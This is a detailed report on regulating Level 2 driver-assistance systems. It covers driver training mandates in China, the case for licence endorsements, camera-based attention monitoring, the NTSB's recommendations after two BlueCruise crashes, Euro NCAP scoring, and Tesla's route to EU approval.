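China's government is now turning this kind of training into a legal requirement. It first told makers of Level 2 cars to set up a system for informing their users, in *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, a guide to approving, recalling and updating connected cars. In September 2025 the industry ministry published a draft safety standard that went further. *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (Ge, 2025) reports that the draft required confirmation, each time the car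 started, of whether the driver had completed training on the system.

A second draft followed in April 2026. *China Proposes Tougher L2 Safety Rules and Globalizes L3 Data Recording Standard* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports that carmakers would have to prove that drivers had been trained before the system could activate. The final version came out in the summer. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists user training among the subjects the standard regulates, along with user instructions, data recording and how the car communicates with its driver. Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026) confirms that the standard is mandatory and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

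China is the most important precedent because so many new cars there have Level 2 systems. Ge reports that 63% of new passenger cars sold there had them by mid-2025, nearly 7.8 million cars in about half a year. It would not be feasible to give that many people a practical test with a human examiner, so it makes sense for the state to set the rule and the carmaker to do the training.

Chinese regulators also see training as a supplement to driver attention. Their April draft combined training with stricter checks on the driver's hands and eyes. It required hands on the wheel with no exceptions, which is tougher than the international rules. Drivers who had completed the training would have had to pay as much attention as anyone else.

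A separate draft revision of China's road traffic law would also require training, but for more highly automated vehicles. The *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial companion to the draft, summarises an article requiring owners and managers of these vehicles to receive training, manuals and videos on handling emergencies. When a car is using only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply, including those on driver licensing, so the draft doesn't appear to create a special licence for Level 2.

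### Access that depends on how someone drives

XPeng also used a trial period for City NGP, its system that follows a route through city streets. Owners had to complete seven days and 100 km of driving before they could use it on all available roads, according to AutoFutures. The company wanted to make sure drivers knew the safety procedures.

A requirement like this measures how much someone has driven, not how well. At 40 km/h, 100 km takes two and a half hours. If a system misses one serious hazard every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, more than 99% of drivers would complete the trial without seeing a miss. They would have learned to use the controls, but might also have come to trust the system too much.

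A carmaker could set a stricter condition using the driver-facing camera. It might unlock hands-free driving only for people who rarely look away for more than two seconds, and lock it again if their record deteriorates. Of the four forms, only this one would test sustained attention directly, and it would do so continuously.

Two of the three groups in the Volvo study relaxed only after the first fortnight, so a seven-day trial would have missed the change. A carmaker would have to keep checking drivers for months, which would make the licence a form of driver monitoring.

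Drivers could reasonably object that the car would record their faces for long periods, and that a badly calibrated camera could lock out someone who wears sunglasses or sits unusually low. Independent auditors would need to see how the company sets its threshold, because a stricter threshold would let fewer people use a function they have paid for.

### The case for a licence

Someone can support an extra test without believing that training can replace attention. Current methods of informing drivers are poor. Guidehouse Insights says that American car buyers often know more about the technology than the salespeople they meet, and that most Tesla owners accept software updates without studying the notes. At the Melbourne conference, Trent McNeil, an engineer at Ford Australia, said that buyers go home excited about the new car and don't remember much of a 30-second sales pitch. Audi encouraged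 its dealers to invite customers back for a "second handover" after a week or two, once they had questions to ask.

All of this depends on the driver being interested. A test that blocks the system until the driver passes also reaches people who never open the manual, and it could correct some of their mistaken beliefs. Some of the owners who told IIHS they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving presumably knew they shouldn't. Others may have thought the car would warn them of any danger, and ten minutes of instruction could fix that.

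A test also makes the duty to supervise explicit, so a driver who has answered a question about it can't easily say afterwards that nobody explained it. A carmaker might misuse this by pointing to the passed test when the real fault was a system that swerved without warning, but drivers are still better off knowing the rule.

If drivers needed a licence endorsement to use a Level 2 system, the state could withdraw the endorsement and leave the rest of the licence in place. Courts may hesitate to take away someone's whole licence for looking at a phone, since the person may need it to get to work. They might be more willing to withdraw the endorsement, because the person could still drive without the system. Strict entry requirements would also be easier to defend than they are for an ordinary driving test, because people who failed could still drive, would miss only a convenience, and would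 still have the car's emergency braking.

It is less certain that revoking the endorsement would make anyone safer. A driver who loses it for using a phone may keep using the phone while driving manually, when the car will drift out of its lane if they look down. Revocation would work best as a deterrent, but only if drivers expected to be caught. Police could rarely catch them, so the car would probably have to report them.

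Finally, drivers may take an endorsement as proof of their ability. A "Level 2 qualified" entry on a licence could make them more confident but no safer, as skid training did in Finland, especially if they had heard that it entitled them to relax.

### Existing drivers, borrowed cars and new software

The largest practical problem is the number of people who already have a licence. In RAC's *Could smart cars send drivers back to school?*, Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, says changing the test for learners is the easier part. He says the "bigger challenge" is informing the roughly 40 million British licence holders who don't expect to take another test.

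Britain could not retest them in any reasonable time. Examiners carried out about 2.16 million practical tests in a year, and waiting times had only just dropped below 20 weeks, according to Jervis, in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*. At that rate it would take

40 million / 2.16 million per year ≈ 18.5 years

to test every existing driver once, with no capacity left for learners. If only a tenth of them wanted to use a Level 2 system, testing them would still take nearly two years of the entire service. An online theory test would avoid the queue, but it would bring back the weaknesses of a quiz.

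Existing drivers might also resist. Many have used adaptive cruise control and lane centring for years, and a government introducing an endorsement would have to decide whether to switch off features they had already paid for. The usual compromise is to exempt current users, but according to the attention studies, they are the people most likely to have stopped watching the road.

Several people may also drive the same car, whereas a licence belongs to one person. A test linked to the owner's phone would not assess the owner's husband, daughter or colleague. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash was registered to someone other than its driver, so she might not have been tested under such a scheme.

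China's September 2025 draft tried to address this by requiring confirmation at every start. How well that would work depends on how the car confirms it. A camera that recognises faces could match the driver to a training record, but drivers would soon tap a button marked "I have completed the training" out of habit. The draft traffic law would leave the same gap for anyone who borrows a car, because its training is for owners and managers.

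The problem is harder with rental cars. A traveller who collects an unfamiliar model at an airport late at night is tired and does not want to take a test at the desk. The rental company could keep the system off for anyone without a training record, which seems acceptable because the car drives well without it. The company would have to accept disappointing customers who chose the car for that function.

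Used cars are harder to cover because there may be no dealer and no handover. New rules for carmakers also take years to reach them. SESEC (2025) reports that China's first draft would have applied to newly approved models from January 2027 and to models already approved from January 2028. Older cars would presumably stay on the road with the systems they were built with.

A general endorsement also can't cover the differences between brands. Only some cars require hands on the wheel, and a car may stop at all red lights, most of them or none. The Mach-E's 65 mph rule applied to only one generation of one company's cars. A driver who has passed a test on one system may carry the wrong expectations into the next, and could be worse off than someone who expects nothing from either. The alternative is a separate test for each system, which would be tedious for a family with two cars and unworkable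 for a car-sharing customer.

The software also changes, and XPENG's *P7 User Manual* (2023) tells owners to learn the latest functions and precautions after each upgrade before using the car. In March 2026 the company was preparing to send users an entirely new driving model, according to Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. A driver who had learned where the old software tended to fail would have to learn this again for the new software, and at first nobody could say with much confidence where it would fail.

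European car licences are normally valid for 15 years. If a carmaker changes its system four times a year, a driver tested on the day the licence is issued will see 60 changes before it expires. A carmaker can handle this better than a state can, because it can lock a new function until the owner passes a new test, as XPeng did with the P7. It has less reason to require a test when an update changes how the car behaves without adding a function, although such an update may be the most likely to surprise an experienced driver.

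A test that covered only the duty to watch the road would avoid most of these difficulties, but nearly all drivers would already have heard of that duty.

### What airline pilots have that drivers would not

Supporters of a special licence sometimes point to airline pilots, who supervise automation for hours and need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of airliner. The type rating is the closest thing to a serious licence for supervising automation. A pilot who moves from a Boeing 737 to an Airbus A320 studies the new aircraft's systems, practises normal flight and emergencies in a full simulator and must pass a check before carrying passengers.

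The training doesn't stop there. Airline pilots go back to the simulator at regular intervals, typically every six months to a year, and can lose the right to fly the type if they don't meet the standard. Suppose Britain wanted to give the same treatment to a tenth of its licence holders, at one simulator day a year each. With 250 working days a year, it would need

4 million / 250 = 16,000 simulators

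in constant use, as well as the instructors to run them.

Pilots also work in pairs. One flies while the other monitors, and airline procedures specify what each must check and say aloud, and when. If one misses a change, the other has a chance to catch it. A driver has no second driver and no checklist, and any passenger is more likely to distract than to help.

Pilots usually have much more time to react than drivers, which is probably more important than any of this. An airliner cruising at 11,000 metres that starts to sink at 10 metres a second will take about 18 minutes to reach sea level. Air traffic controllers keep other aircraft miles away, and there are no stationary obstacles on the route. Pilots sometimes have only seconds, particularly during take-off and landing, but both pilots are concentrating on the flight then. A driver at 75 mph may have four seconds at any point in the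 journey, including on monotonous stretches. A pilot can look down at a chart in cruise because the space around the aircraft is empty, and training can't give a driver that space on a motorway.

Even with these advantages, pilots miss things. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 747-400 as they flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude closely, but paid much less attention to the displays that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that the automation had accepted a mode they had selected, or to notice when it changed mode by itself. In some cases they looked at the display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

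The researchers filled the hour with difficult events, so the study doesn't show how often pilots miss such changes on an ordinary flight. The design of the displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding also contributed, and better training might reduce those gaps. But these were professional pilots with a type rating for that aircraft, and they knew researchers were recording their eye movements in the simulator. A driver with a Level 2 endorsement would have had a few hours of instruction, perhaps several years and many software updates earlier.

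## Can the car keep its driver attentive?

A car can check its driver many times a second throughout a trip, whereas a licence test checks the driver once, perhaps years earlier. Most Level 2 systems already monitor the driver in some form. How much this helps depends on what the sensors measure, how soon the car warns an inattentive driver, and what happens if the driver ignores the warnings.

### From sensor to lockout

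In a driver monitoring system, a sensor repeatedly measures something about the driver, such as the force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes, and software uses each reading to classify the driver as attentive or inattentive. Inattention starts a timer, and a sign of attention resets it. If the timer reaches a set limit, the car issues a warning, then stronger ones until the driver responds.

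According to the NTSB, the software in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E sorts the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver usually gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. A driver looking at the instrument panel gets the message first and the chime three seconds later. The car then gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

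Some cars also lock the driver out of the assistance system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Autopilot first displayed a grey icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped. In the last stage the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and kept Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

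Lockouts are fairly common among regular users. In an IIHS survey, 44% of Super Cruise users and 38% of Tesla users had experienced one, according to *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force on the wheel | Something has moved the wheel recently | A hand resting still; where the driver is looking |
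| Touch sensors in the wheel rim | A hand is on the wheel now | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera estimate of head direction | The driver is facing the road | Eyes lowered to a phone while the head stays still |
| Camera estimate of eye direction | Roughly where the driver is looking | An object in the line of sight; whether the driver is thinking about the road |

A force sensor may warn a careful driver who keeps a still hand on the wheel, but fail to warn one who is reading messages and nudges the wheel now and then. Carsten and colleagues prefer touch sensors, and report one supplier's claim that its product can tell a full grip from a fingertip in under half a second. But a driver can read while holding the wheel properly.

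Cameras come closer to measuring attention. Engineers distinguish "owl" movements, where the driver turns the whole head, from "lizard" movements, where mainly the eyes move. Dark sunglasses, bright sunlight or a badly placed steering wheel can make the camera lose track of the eyes. The software can then fall back on head position, but it will miss lizard movements. Some drivers also deliberately fool the sensors, and carmakers have to keep updating their systems to catch them.

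No sensor on the market can detect what a driver is thinking about. People who are daydreaming or absorbed in a phone call tend to stare straight ahead and check the edges of the scene less, so a simple gaze monitor would classify them as attentive. According to Carsten and colleagues, carmakers told a European Commission working group that their technology could not detect this pattern. A camera also would not have helped the drivers on the Swedish test track who looked straight at an obstacle and expected the car to brake.

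### Would stricter limits have helped in San Antonio?

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter limits than Ford used in 2022. Its limits aren't legal requirements, but a carmaker needs to meet them to earn points. The table compares the two sets of limits, using Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) and its companion for Level 2 systems, the *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026).

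| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 to 4 seconds; with Level 2 on, a 3-second limit may become 4.5 seconds in easier conditions |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | Long enough to take in the situation |

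The NTSB gives the last figure as two seconds, based on the October 2025 version of the rules. The July 2026 version describes the reset in words, and Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) tells laboratories to use the duration the carmaker declares. Carmakers may also use other methods to detect repeated glances.

The San Antonio driver's two warnings allow a rough test of these limits. They came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for five or eight seconds. His first long look away therefore began 34 to 37 seconds before the crash, and his second 13 to 16 seconds before. He also looked away for four of the last five seconds. The NTSB's total of 14 to 20 seconds looking away includes all of the first look, most of which came just before the last 30 seconds.

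| Limit | When the warning would have come, in seconds before the crash |
|---|---|
| Ford's actual chimes | 29 and 8 |
| 3 seconds in one look | 31 to 34, and 10 to 13 |
| 4.5 seconds in one look | 29.5 to 32.5, and 8.5 to 11.5 |
| 10 seconds in total within 30, without a reset | 8 to 14 |

The three-second limit would have produced the second warning two to five seconds sooner, when the Honda was at least 330 metres ahead instead of about 270. The relaxed limit of 4.5 seconds might have produced it only half a second sooner.

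The ten-second total is harder to apply. The driver probably looked at the road for two seconds at some point between his two long looks away, which would have restarted the count. The count might then have reached ten seconds only in the last few seconds, too late for him to stop, or not at all.

Requiring a two-second look at the road after each warning might have made more difference. Ford's system accepted a glance of 0.2 seconds as enough. If the chime 8 seconds before the crash had continued until the driver had looked at the road for two seconds, and he had looked up at once, he would still have been about 200 metres from the Honda when it stopped. He needed about 130 metres to brake to a halt. He would still have had to recognise that the Honda was stationary, but he would have had a proper chance to do so.

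An earlier warning would not necessarily have kept the driver's attention, since he went back to the screen after both warnings he got. Euro NCAP offers a bonus to Level 2 systems that drivers can't use for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. Ford's system had recorded two within half a minute, and it might well have recorded a third if it had a stricter limit on looking away.

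### A phone in front of the windscreen

The Philadelphia driver got a warning 26 seconds before her crash, but none in the last five seconds, when she was probably looking at a phone. NTSB investigators tried to reproduce this in another Mach-E. A volunteer sat in the same position, held a phone at the top of the steering wheel and looked at it. The software always classified him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

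The software could estimate his gaze precisely enough to detect when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen. But the camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so the phone was outside its view.

Euro NCAP now awards points to cars that detect phones in several positions, including on the upper part of the wheel to either side. But its test for phones held in front of the windscreen leaves out the area straight ahead of the driver. A car could earn full points and still miss a phone held there, which may be where the Philadelphia driver held hers. A second camera with a view of the driver's hands could help, at extra cost.

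Ford's camera system was also not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness alert that detects unsteady steering, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it is unavailable when BlueCruise is on, even though research suggests that Level 2 can make tired drivers sleepier at night.

### What drivers learned from Autopilot's reminders

Drivers adapt to monitoring, as IIHS and MIT found when they lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people for a month. None of them had used a Level 2 system before. Each had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, more than most buyers get. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only through force on the steering wheel and use of certain controls.

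The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. Sixteen warning sequences ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

| Warnings per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders only | 262 | 331 | +26% |
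| Warnings that went further | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Over the month, drivers learned to respond before the warnings became serious, but they also triggered more warnings. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. After a reminder stopped, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey argues that drivers will nudge the wheel if they are trained to.

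The force sensor was also often wrong. In about half of the first-stage reminders that researchers could check, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The reminder could also distract drivers because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

The researchers examined only the ten seconds on either side of each warning, so the results don't show how attentive drivers were for the rest of the trip. In about a third of the first-stage reminders, the researchers could not determine where the driver was looking. Most of the lockouts came from one person, and a month may be too short for habits to settle. The study did not measure crash risk.

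The drop in serious warnings is still encouraging because it shows that drivers quickly adapt to the car's requirements, even ones they had been ignoring. With Autopilot, they learned to move the wheel because the car measured that. If a car required them to look at the road for two seconds, they might learn to do that, which would be far more useful. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could also warn sooner and escalate faster for drivers who keep setting off reminders.

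The lockout message needs work too. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds. They may not have understood that it was unavailable for the rest of the trip.

### Ratings and American research

IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in 2024. It tests how accurately a car tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and how easily someone could defeat the car's check for hands on the wheel.

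The NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, yet the two crashes exposed weaknesses in its design. The two organisations also disagreed about some cars, which suggests that experts have not agreed on what makes a good safeguard.

NHTSA is studying how to test driver monitoring objectively and repeatably, and presented its first results at a public meeting in November 2025. It had earlier told the NTSB that it knew enough to write performance standards without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping. When the NTSB published its report in March 2026, NHTSA had not made progress towards a rule.

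Euro NCAP's grading of Level 2 systems deals directly with the worry that a more capable system makes drivers less attentive. It gives a car up to 100 points for how well it assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged, and then counts only the lower score:

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement)

Suppose a car scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 85 for safety backup. The assistance score is capped at the engagement score, so the total is 60 + 85 = 145, which earns a "good" grade. Better lane centring would add nothing, but raising engagement to 90 would bring the total to 175, or "very good". A carmaker that wants credit for a more capable system therefore has to improve engagement as well. The engagement score also covers marketing. A system gets 10 points if its name includes a form of "assist" and none if it includes "auto" or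 "pilot".

### Sharing the steering

Monitoring is meant to restore attention after the driver has lost it. Another approach is to leave the driver some of the work. With shared steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while lane centring stays on. Other systems switch lane centring off as soon as the driver steers, so a driver who steers away from a lorry may have to reactivate it afterwards.

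IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports on an online survey of 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. Participants watched videos from the driver's viewpoint and said what they would do. In one, a pickup towing a trailer was touching the lane line. Owners whose cars had shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would pass it hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving.

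Each group included one hands-free and one hands-required system, so the difference isn't simply between those two types. Most owners believed their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the effect may come from habit rather than knowledge, which would make it hard to reproduce with a course. But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas and Cadillacs, and drivers' predictions of what they would do are weaker evidence than their actual behavior.

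Shared steering may also help because it makes lane centring less precise. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura suggesting that drivers rely on the system less when they can feel the car wander slightly. The wandering restores some of the feedback that keeps drivers looking at the road when they use only cruise control. But it also makes the system less pleasant to use, and shared steering works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed shared steering in both fatal crashes, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have only been resting her forearms on it.

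Euro NCAP tests for shared steering by having the car swerve gently within its lane at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole. The car scores well if the steering wheel is easy to turn and lane centring continues throughout.

### Limits on speed, braking and roads

Carmakers can also make lapses in attention less dangerous, for example by preventing a Level 2 system from driving faster than it can detect and respond to hazards. Suppose a car can reliably identify a stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead, takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s². By the earlier stopping formula, it can stop in time from speeds up to about 67 mph. From 113 mph, the top speed of BlueCruise's hands-required mode, it would need more than 200 metres. A lower maximum speed would also give the driver more time to correct a mistake.

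The limit should also depend on the road. BlueCruise did not become stricter in the Philadelphia roadworks, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit lower. It could have reduced its maximum speed there or warned the driver sooner about looking away. Drivers might find this annoying, but they could still drive manually.

Ford also lets drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, though the braking turns back on the next time they start the car. Requiring it to stay on would fix an obvious weakness with little inconvenience to the driver. It would not have prevented either crash, because emergency braking was switched on in both cars but never activated.

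Restricting a system to suitable roads has a similar limitation. Ford's cars allow hands-free driving only in Blue Zones, away from junctions and pedestrians, so the restriction doesn't rely on the driver's judgement. The NTSB considers this restriction a safety benefit. But both crashes happened in hands-free mode on motorways that Ford had approved. Suitable roads present fewer hazards, but they are also more monotonous, which may be why drivers pay less attention on them.

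A more promising idea is to connect the driver monitor to the emergency systems. Euro NCAP awards points to cars that make collision warnings or emergency braking more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away. This is a sensible way to balance missed hazards against false alarms. An attentive driver will probably deal with a stopped car without help, so an early warning is mostly a nuisance, but for a driver looking at a screen it may be worth a few false alarms. The added sensitivity can help only if the car's sensors detect the hazard.

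### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days. Its requests on driver attention and system design were:

- **NHTSA** should require every new car with Level 2 to have driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to keep looks away short.
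- **Ford** should make the same improvements to monitoring in its new cars. It should also require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and set tighter speed limits that take account of traffic and road complexity.
- **The US Department of Transportation** should publish guidelines for all carmakers on designing Level 2 systems that keep drivers engaged, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can handle.

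The NTSB also repeated an older request that NHTSA require all new vehicles to have technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. In the Philadelphia crash, such technology might have mattered more than any change to BlueCruise.

The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles. Warning limits and timers are set in software, so a carmaker could in principle change them in cars already on the road. However, an older camera may not be able to detect a phone.

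The recommendations do not include extra driver training. The NTSB argues that instructions and warnings have had limited effect, and that designing systems to keep drivers engaged is a stronger approach. The six crashes it has investigated are consistent with this view, but it has not yet shown that cars with these safeguards crash less.

### Nuisance warnings

Stricter monitoring will produce more warnings, and some will be wrong or unnecessary. In the Autopilot study, drivers who already had a hand on the wheel got a reminder at least once every eight miles on average. People who get that many false reminders may stop taking the true ones seriously or look for a way to silence them all.

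It's unclear how strict a car can be before drivers reject the system. Carsten and colleagues report a supplier's comment that truck drivers found warnings after two seconds annoying, but the supplier cited no study. The researchers think three seconds would be better, and say that carmakers were pushing for longer. Carmakers have a commercial reason to want fewer warnings, but they may be right that drivers will reject a system that warns them every time they look at a mirror.

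Euro NCAP tries to balance these concerns. Its testers record irrelevant warnings while driving on public roads, and it can withhold points if a feature is seriously unacceptable to drivers. It also lets carmakers use different methods to detect looks at mirrors and at a screen.

The camera also has to work for different people. Euro NCAP requires carmakers to show that their systems work by day and by night for drivers aged 16 to 80, with all skin tones, a range of eye shapes and clear glasses. If a driver wears very dark sunglasses or a cap, the car only has to tell them if monitoring has stopped working. To earn monitoring points for a Level 2 system, the car must then switch that system off within ten seconds. Switching it off is safer than letting it continue without monitoring, but a driver who needs dark glasses may lose the system on every sunny day.

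### Privacy

A camera that watches the driver's face collects sensitive information, even if the carmaker never stores the video. The Mach-E's monitoring module recorded a single picture of the driver, as well as five seconds of gaze data before the San Antonio crash. Ford also collected data from a random sample of cars, including the time, the speed and whether the driver was looking at the road. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, although owners can opt out later and keep using it. Someone who borrows the car may never have agreed to share data.

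Most monitoring doesn't require this data to leave the car. The software can estimate where the driver is looking, give a warning if necessary and delete the image a moment later. Lockouts require only a count of recent warnings.

Investigators and researchers need more data. Without the stored gaze data, the NTSB could not have reconstructed where the San Antonio driver was looking. But insurers, employers and the police might want the same records for other reasons. A reasonable compromise would be to keep detailed data only after a crash and to limit by law who can see it. Drivers who trust those limits may also be less likely to cover the camera.

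## What do the law and the courts now require of drivers and makers?

In Europe, the United States and China, a person who switches on a Level 2 system is still legally the driver. If the car hits someone while the driver is looking at a phone, prosecutors can charge the driver and the victim can sue, much as if the driver had been steering. Lawmakers have also begun to place duties on the maker, mainly to keep the driver attentive and to describe the system honestly. European regulators can impose these duties before a system goes on sale, while in the United States they come mostly from recalls and lawsuits afterwards.

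### The driver is still the driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Laws against careless driving, speeding, drink-driving and phone use apply whether or not a system is steering. Mütze (2024) notes in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence.

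The legal position changes at Level 3. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it and be ready to step in immediately, so cars with Level 2 systems do not qualify.

Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, argues that an ordinary person would see very little difference between the two kinds of car on a motorway. Both steer, keep their distance and may change lanes. The driver's legal position depends largely on which level the maker chooses to declare.

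### What UN Regulation No. 171 requires of makers

UN Regulation No. 171 has been in force since September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for Level 2 systems. It applies in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States or Canada.

Before selling a car with a Level 2 system, the maker must convince an approval authority that the system checks whether drivers are engaged and warns them if not. Once the cars are on the road, the maker must report safety problems. Its advertising must not overstate what the system can do.

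The regulation doesn't require the system to handle every situation that might arise within its operating conditions. In Mütze's examples, the system might fail to detect an obstacle in the lane that isn't another road user, or be unable to get around a roundabout. Regulators accept these limits because the driver is there to handle such situations.

Mütze thinks this reasoning undermines itself, because regulators accept a weaker system on the grounds that a human supervises it, then require a camera because humans supervise badly. He adds that the camera can't show whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it. He also objects that the first version of the rules let drivers look away for up to five seconds, two and a half times as long as he says is considered safe.

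A separate EU rule requires every new car sold in the EU since July 2026, with or without Level 2, to have a camera-based or similar system that warns distracted drivers. At higher speeds, the system must warn drivers after they have looked down for about 3.5 seconds.

### Hands off the wheel, and manoeuvres the driver didn't start

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that would let a Level 2 system start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, without the driver confirming it. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the driver could have both hands off the wheel when this happened on a motorway, but would have to hold it on other roads, including city streets. The endorsement did not change the law by itself, because the World Forum also has to adopt amendments and the EU has to add them to its own approval rules.

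These amendments would change what the driver has to do. A driver who confirms a lane change can look in the mirror first and decide whether changing lanes is safe. If the system starts the lane change, the driver has to notice what the car is about to do, judge whether it is safe, and stop it in time if it isn't.

ETSC wants regulators to prohibit hands-free driving at Level 2 and allow it only in Level 3 cars. It argues that drivers will confuse hands-free assistance with real automation. It took this position in *UK permits hands-off Level 2 driver assistance system* (2023), after Britain allowed Ford to offer BlueCruise on some stretches of motorway. Mütze adds that regulators should not allow more comfort functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

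Carmakers and some regulators think a camera is an adequate safeguard. In 2024 the EU exempted Ford and BMW from the hands-on rule. The makers' argument is reasonable, because a camera checks where the driver is looking, while a driver can satisfy a force sensor by nudging the wheel. Tesla also cites crash data in its evidence file for European approval, but the data don't show that the system caused the lower collision rates.

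Mütze discusses a study that found Tesla drivers did not place a dangerous degree of trust in Autopilot. The study's explanation was that Autopilot made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. If so, he points out, drivers can supervise the system safely only as long as it regularly fails, and no regulator could require that.

ETSC makes a better case against Level 2 in general than against hands-free driving. Much of its evidence comes from systems that required hands on the wheel, and some of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track were holding the wheel. Keeping hands on the wheel does save the time needed to reach for it. If reaching takes half a second, a car at 75 mph covers about 17 metres in that time.

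Level 3 systems, ETSC's preferred alternative, are also harder to buy than they were. In 2024, Mütze could cite systems already on the market, but Mercedes-Benz has since dropped its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. A ban on hands-free Level 2 would now leave most European buyers with a hands-on Level 2 system.

### Tesla's route to European approval

Rather than wait for the UN amendments, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which lets a country approve technology that existing rules don't allow if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is valid only in that country at first, but others can choose to accept it. The Dutch authority RDW approved Tesla's system in April 2026, and Italy became the twelfth EU country to accept it in November, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

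Approval for the whole EU requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals. The member states held no vote at two meetings (The News International, *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026), and the European Commission then moved the next meeting to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026).

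The population rule gives large countries a lot of influence. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's people, so if both had voted against the system, Tesla would have needed nearly every other country to vote for it. Both had pressed Tesla for changes. The French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July, but on 4 December he announced that France would vote for it. If the 12 countries that have accepted the system also vote for it, Tesla will need two more countries, and the countries in favour must together have enough people to satisfy the population rule.

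To win this support, Tesla tightened driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and reduced how far above the speed limit a driver can set it from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Under firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 31 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 17 metres from 55 km/h, not counting the distance it travels before the driver reacts.

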